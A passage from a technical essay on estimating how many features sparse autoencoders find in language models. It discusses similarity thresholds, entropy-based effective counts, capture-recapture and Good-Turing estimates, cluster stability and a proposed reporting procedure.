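When features are separate, the count can stay the same over a range of thresholds. For example, neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart. Suppose that SAEs from different seeds find all five directions but miss each by up to 10 degrees. Two latents for the same feature are then at most 20 degrees apart, with a cosine of at least 0.94, and latents for different features are at least 52 degrees apart, with a cosine of at most 0.62. At any threshold between 0.62 and 0.94, the procedure counts exactly five features.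 A flat stretch like this is evidence of discrete features. If the count instead rises steadily with the threshold, the curve gives no reason to prefer one count over another.

A cosine threshold of 0.7 hardly limits how many features can be counted in a real activation space. GPT-2's 768-dimensional space has room for more than $10^{40}$ directions whose pairwise cosines are all below 0.7. The capacity bounds of Garg and colleagues also allow exponentially many readable features when few are active at once. *Representational Capacity* (2026) argues that the number of features a model can represent depends on both its dimension and how much overlap between features it can tolerate, and that this tolerance emerges from training. A researcher's threshold of 0.7 is a different kind of tolerance, and there is no reason to expect the two to be equal.

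The same threshold can also affect SAE designs differently. According to *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), most pairs of latents in standard SAEs are nearly perpendicular. MP-SAE, which selects latents one at a time, can keep closely aligned latents as long as they don't fire on the same input. Removing near-copies would therefore delete more latents from an MP-SAE, including some that respond to different things.

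### Weighting latents by their activity

Instead of deciding which latents to include, one can weight them by how much they contribute. If latent $j$ has a share $a_j$ of the total activity, the effective number of latents is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_j a_j \log a_j\Big).$$

The sum is the entropy of the shares, which is largest when all the shares are equal. Four latents with equal shares have an effective number of 4. Three latents with shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 have an effective number of about 2.8, slightly below 3 because one share is larger than the others. The energy shares that Suvorikova and colleagues use in their transport plans could serve as the weights.

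The effective number can be computed without a similarity threshold, and it changes little when a dictionary gains a few latents that rarely fire. But ignoring rare latents is a serious drawback when counting concepts. If the three latents above still account for 99% of the activity and another 1,000 share the remaining 1%, the dictionary has 1,003 latents, but its effective number rises only from 2.8 to 3.2. If each of the 1,000 represents a rare concept, the effective number leaves out nearly all of them.

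The effective number also changes when a latent splits. If the latent with a share of 0.5 splits into two with 0.25 each, the effective number rises from 2.8 to 4, even if the reconstruction is identical.

Effective rank, which Gerasimov and colleagues used to measure the dimension of a set of latents, applies this formula to the singular values of the decoder directions. *From Flat to Hierarchical* instead measures the effective rank of a matrix that records how strongly each pair of latents fires together. These measures can disagree even for two latents:

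| Two latents | By activity shares | By decoder directions | By joint firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| At right angles, always firing together in the ratio 3 to 4 | 1.9 | 2 | 1 |
| Same direction, each covering half of the inputs | 2 | 1 | 2 |

In the first row, the two latents could be parts of one concept, or two concepts that never occur apart in this data. In the second row, they could be two halves of a split latent. A researcher who reports an "effective number of concepts" therefore needs to say what they are counting.

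Any count that weights latents by activity also changes with the evaluation text. Suvorikova and colleagues found different levels of agreement on family stories and animal stories, and shifts in how much energy each latent carried accounted for 64% of the difference.

### Estimating what the runs have missed

The counts so far cover only latents that some SAE has found. Biologists have a similar problem when they want to know how many fish are in a lake. In capture-recapture, they catch and mark some fish, release them, and later make a second catch. If they mark 100 fish and then find marks on 30 of the next 100, it seems that about 30% of the fish in the lake are marked, so the total is about 333. In general, with catches of $n_1$ and $n_2$ and an overlap of $m$, the estimate is

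$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

The method can be used to count things other than animals. The *‘mark-and-recapture’ directory*, a reading list on gwern.net, includes a paper on the size of the World Wide Web. Researchers do not seem to have published capture-recapture estimates for SAEs, so the calculations here are only illustrations.

Each training run can play the part of a catch. The two Llama SAEs trained by Paulo and Belrose had 131,072 latents each and shared 30% of them, which gives

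$$\hat N = \frac{131{,}072^2}{0.3 \times 131{,}072} \approx 437{,}000.$$

The formula assumes that both runs draw from the same fixed list, that every feature is equally easy to find, and that the researcher can always recognise a feature when it turns up again. All three assumptions are doubtful for SAEs, so the result may not be a reliable estimate of how many features Llama 3 8B has at that layer, including those that neither SAE found.

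#### Unequal chances of being found

Paulo and Belrose's Pythia SAEs provide a direct check on the assumption of equal chances. Two of these SAEs, with 32,768 latents each, shared 42% of their latents, which suggests a total of about 78,000 by the formula. But with nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each one had no match in any of the other eight. That is about 11,500 latents per SAE, or 103,000 across all nine, so the latents found in only one SAE outnumber the estimated total.

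When some features are easier to find than others, the estimate is too low because the features that both runs find are mostly the easy ones. Suppose there are 10,000 features. Every run finds the same 1,000, and each of the other 9,000 has a one-in-nine chance of being found in a given run. A run then finds 2,000 features on average, and two runs share about 1,111. The formula gives an estimate of 3,600, just over a third of the true number.

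If one knows each latent's reappearance probability, one can correct for this. A feature with a one-in-nine chance is missing from most runs, so each such feature found in a run stands for nine in the full list. The corrected estimate is

$$\hat N = \sum_i \frac{1}{p_i},$$

where the sum goes over all the latents in one run. In the example, this gives $1{,}000 + 1{,}000 \times 9 = 10{,}000$, as it should.

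The GPT-2 SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained from 96 seeds are a good place to try the correction:

| Latents in one SAE | Number | Reappearance probability | Estimated number in the full list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 8,600 | Close to 1 | 8,600 |
| In between | 6,200 | About 0.6 on average | At least 10,400 |
| Unstable | 1,600 | At most 0.05 | At least 32,000 |

The total is at least 51,000. For the same SAEs, the simple formula gives about 22,000, based on an average 75% chance that a latent has a match in another run. Nearly two thirds of the 51,000 comes from the unstable latents, which make up a tenth of the dictionary. If each of them had a reappearance probability of 0.01, they would represent about 160,000 features instead of 32,000. With 95 comparison runs, it is very hard to distinguish a probability of 0.01 from one of 0.001, so the data barely constrain how large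 the total could be.

The same reasoning shows why a deduplicated pool is a poor estimate of the total. Suppose for simplicity that the three groups have reappearance probabilities of 1, 0.6 and 0.02. The pool would then contain about 16,000 latents after one run, 34,000 after ten and 88,000 after 96. Nearly all the latents added after the tenth run would be unstable.

#### New "species" in every run

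Some latents may be unstable because their directions are arbitrary, rather than because they represent rare features. In the earlier example of a plane that activations fill evenly, each run can place three evenly spaced latents at any angle with equally good results. Two such runs share on average 76% of their latents at a matching threshold of 0.7, 43% at 0.9 and 14% at 0.99. With three latents in each run, the capture-recapture estimates of the total are about 4, 7 and 22.

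The plane has no fixed set of features for these numbers to estimate. Each run creates new directions, and more of them count as new species under a stricter threshold. In a plane, new directions eventually run out, but in a subspace with hundreds of dimensions, such as the one GPT-2's unstable latents occupy, the supply is practically endless. The 32,000 could therefore stand for 32,000 rare features, or for a smaller number of multi-dimensional concepts that every run divides differently. We can't tell which from the overlap between runs.

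Splitting also makes it unclear how many latents count as recaptures. For example, one run may have a single latent for words starting with L while another has separate latents for uppercase and lowercase, so the same concept gives one capture in the first run and two in the second.

#### Misread marks

A latent counts as recaptured if it is similar enough to an earlier one, so the estimate depends on the matching rule. If a stricter rule halved the overlap between the two Llama SAEs from 30% to 15%, the estimate would double from 437,000 to about 874,000. Missing true matches makes the estimate too high, and counting unrelated latents as matches makes it too low. Without knowing the true matches, a researcher can't tell which error is larger.

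### Predicting the next run

It is easier to predict how many new latents the next run will add than to estimate the total. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019), in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*, study cases where each observation shows several features at once, as a training run shows many latents. Their estimate for the next observation has the same form as a classic formula for animal species:

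$$\text{expected new features} = \frac{\text{features seen in exactly one observation}}{\text{number of observations}}.$$

For the nine Pythia SAEs, this gives $103{,}000/9 \approx 11{,}500$ new latents in a tenth run, or about a third of its dictionary. The formula doesn't require features to be equally easy to find, so it avoids the main weakness of the two-catch estimate. It does assume that features appear independently, which is only roughly true for SAEs because the width is fixed and a new latent must replace another. The prediction applies whether the new latents are rare features or fresh choices of axes, as long as later runs behave like earlier ones.

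Looking further ahead is harder. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) discusses a well-known example from the naturalist Corbet, who spent two years trapping butterflies. He trapped 118 species exactly once, 74 exactly twice, 44 three times, and so on. To predict how many new species another two years would bring, the statisticians Good and Toulmin alternately added and subtracted these counts:

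$$118 - 74 + 44 - 24 + 29 - \dots \approx 75.$$

The sum requires no assumption about how many rare species there are. If the new period is $t$ times as long as the original, the number of species trapped $i$ times is multiplied by $t^i$. This works well when $t$ is at most 1. But for four more years instead of two, $t$ is 2, and the six species that Corbet trapped 15 times would contribute $6 \times 2^{15}$, or about 197,000, to the sum. Later methods reduce the effect of these huge terms, but they still can't extrapolate very far.

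For SAEs, a prediction like this would need the number of latents that appear in exactly one run, exactly two runs, and so on. Researchers who train several SAEs already have these counts and could easily publish them. The counts would show whether additional runs yield fewer and fewer new latents at a given threshold, which is more important for a claim of completeness than an estimate of the total is.

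### Choosing the number of clusters

Clusters avoid the instability of single latents, but someone has to decide how many there should be. A common approach in statistics is to choose the number that is most reproducible when one repeats the analysis on new samples. For SAEs, it could work as follows:

1. Pick a number of clusters, $k$, and divide the latents of two independently trained SAEs into $k$ clusters each.
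2. Take the latents of a third SAE and assign each one to the nearest cluster of the first SAE, then to the nearest cluster of the second. This gives two groupings of the same latents.
3. Measure how far the two groupings agree beyond chance, for instance with the adjusted Rand index.
4. Repeat this for many pairs of SAEs, average the results, and then try other values of $k$.

What the result means depends on what changes between runs. Changing the seed tests the training procedure, and changing the sample of text tests the data. Rerunning k-means on one dictionary tests only the clustering algorithm.

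A number of clusters can be unstable because it doesn't fit the structure. Suppose 60 latents form two broad groups, animals and computer code, and each group contains two real subgroups of 15. With $k = 2$, every run finds the broad groups. With $k = 3$, a run has to split one broad group and leave the other whole, and different runs may choose differently. With $k = 4$, every run finds the subgroups, but suppose that one latent from each subgroup lands in the neighbouring one in the second grouping. If two runs with $k = 3$ are equally likely to split the same group or different ones, the average adjusted Rand index is:

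| Number of clusters | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.83 |

Choosing the number of groups with the highest stability score gives two, although the data contain four real subgroups. Small errors rarely move a latent between broad groups because these are far apart. Finer groups are closer together, so they lose some agreement even when they are real. The dip in stability at three groups and the second peak at four are much more informative than the highest score.

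Choi and colleagues report that agreement for ConSDL falls steadily from 1 to 0.88 as clusters shrink from 192 latents to 3 and their number grows from 64 to 4,096 in the widest dictionary. The most stable choice would therefore be 64 clusters, or possibly fewer if they had tested fewer. One could instead take the largest number that meets a minimum score. If the widest dictionary followed the average scores, a minimum of 0.95 would allow 256 clusters, while 0.85 would allow 4,096, sixteen times as many. These scores also compare cluster centres, so averaging inflates them for large clusters. Scores based on which latents are grouped together would be a fairer test.

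Stable clusters can also have arbitrary boundaries. If latents lie along a continuous scale, such as temperature, k-means with two clusters will cut the scale near the middle every time, even though there is no gap there. Before counting clusters as separate concepts, one should check that there are fewer latents, or fewer activations, near the boundaries than on either side.

### A procedure for reporting a count

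The procedure below is an inference from these results and calculations. It isn't an established standard, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. **State what the count covers.** Name the model, the layer, the training and evaluation data, the SAE design, its width and sparsity, and the matching rule. Do not add up counts from different layers. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents often have a close match in the next layer, so a sum would count many of them repeatedly.
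2. **Vary the seed and the data separately.** Train some SAEs on the same text from different seeds and others on separate samples from the same source. Publish how many latents appear in exactly one run, exactly two runs, and so on.
3. **Give the count as a curve.** Remove near-copies and show how many recurring latents remain at thresholds from, say, 0.5 to 0.95. Do the same for clusters over a range of sizes. Mark the variation across seeds and across data samples on each curve.
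4. **List multi-dimensional groups separately.** If several latents together cover one continuous concept, report one group, its dimension and the range of values it covers, and leave its members out of the count of single latents.
5. **Include a random-network baseline.** Train SAEs in the same way on a copy of the model with random weights, and draw its curves on the same axes.

Separating variation due to seeds from variation due to data is useful because the two can differ a good deal in size. When Suvorikova and colleagues estimated the difference between family and animal stories with five seeds, the standard error was 0.0038 from the choice of seeds and 0.0018 from the choice of evaluation documents. The 95% interval based on seeds was almost three times as wide as the one based on documents, so an error bar from resampled documents alone would have made the result look much more certain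 than it was. Resampling also worked poorly in their simulations when a few rare documents had a large effect, which could easily happen with rare latents.

The baseline is useful even though one can't simply subtract it. Gerasimov and colleagues found far fewer stable latents in a random copy of GPT-2 than in the trained model across a wide range of thresholds, so the count of stable latents partly reflects training. If both models had the same count at some resolution, the count at that resolution would be no evidence of learned concepts.

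Separating groups from single latents requires some judgement. The distinction is clear when the activations within a group's subspace form either separate clusters or one continuous shape. Each cluster counts as a single feature, even if it has no SAE latent of its own. Where the evidence is unclear, the report can list the group as unresolved, with its dimension but no count.

Published results for GPT-2 can fill in part of such a report. The TopK SAEs at layer 7 have 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token, and were trained on a billion tokens of web text. About 7,300 to 8,600 of the 16,384 latents have a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 to some latent in at least 95% of other seeds. This is a range because Gerasimov and colleagues give two different figures for what appears to be the same setting. They also show how the share of stable latents changes with the threshold, in both the trained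 and the random network. Completing the report would still require training SAEs on new samples of text, removing near-copies within each dictionary, and working out which of the remaining latents belong to multi-dimensional groups.
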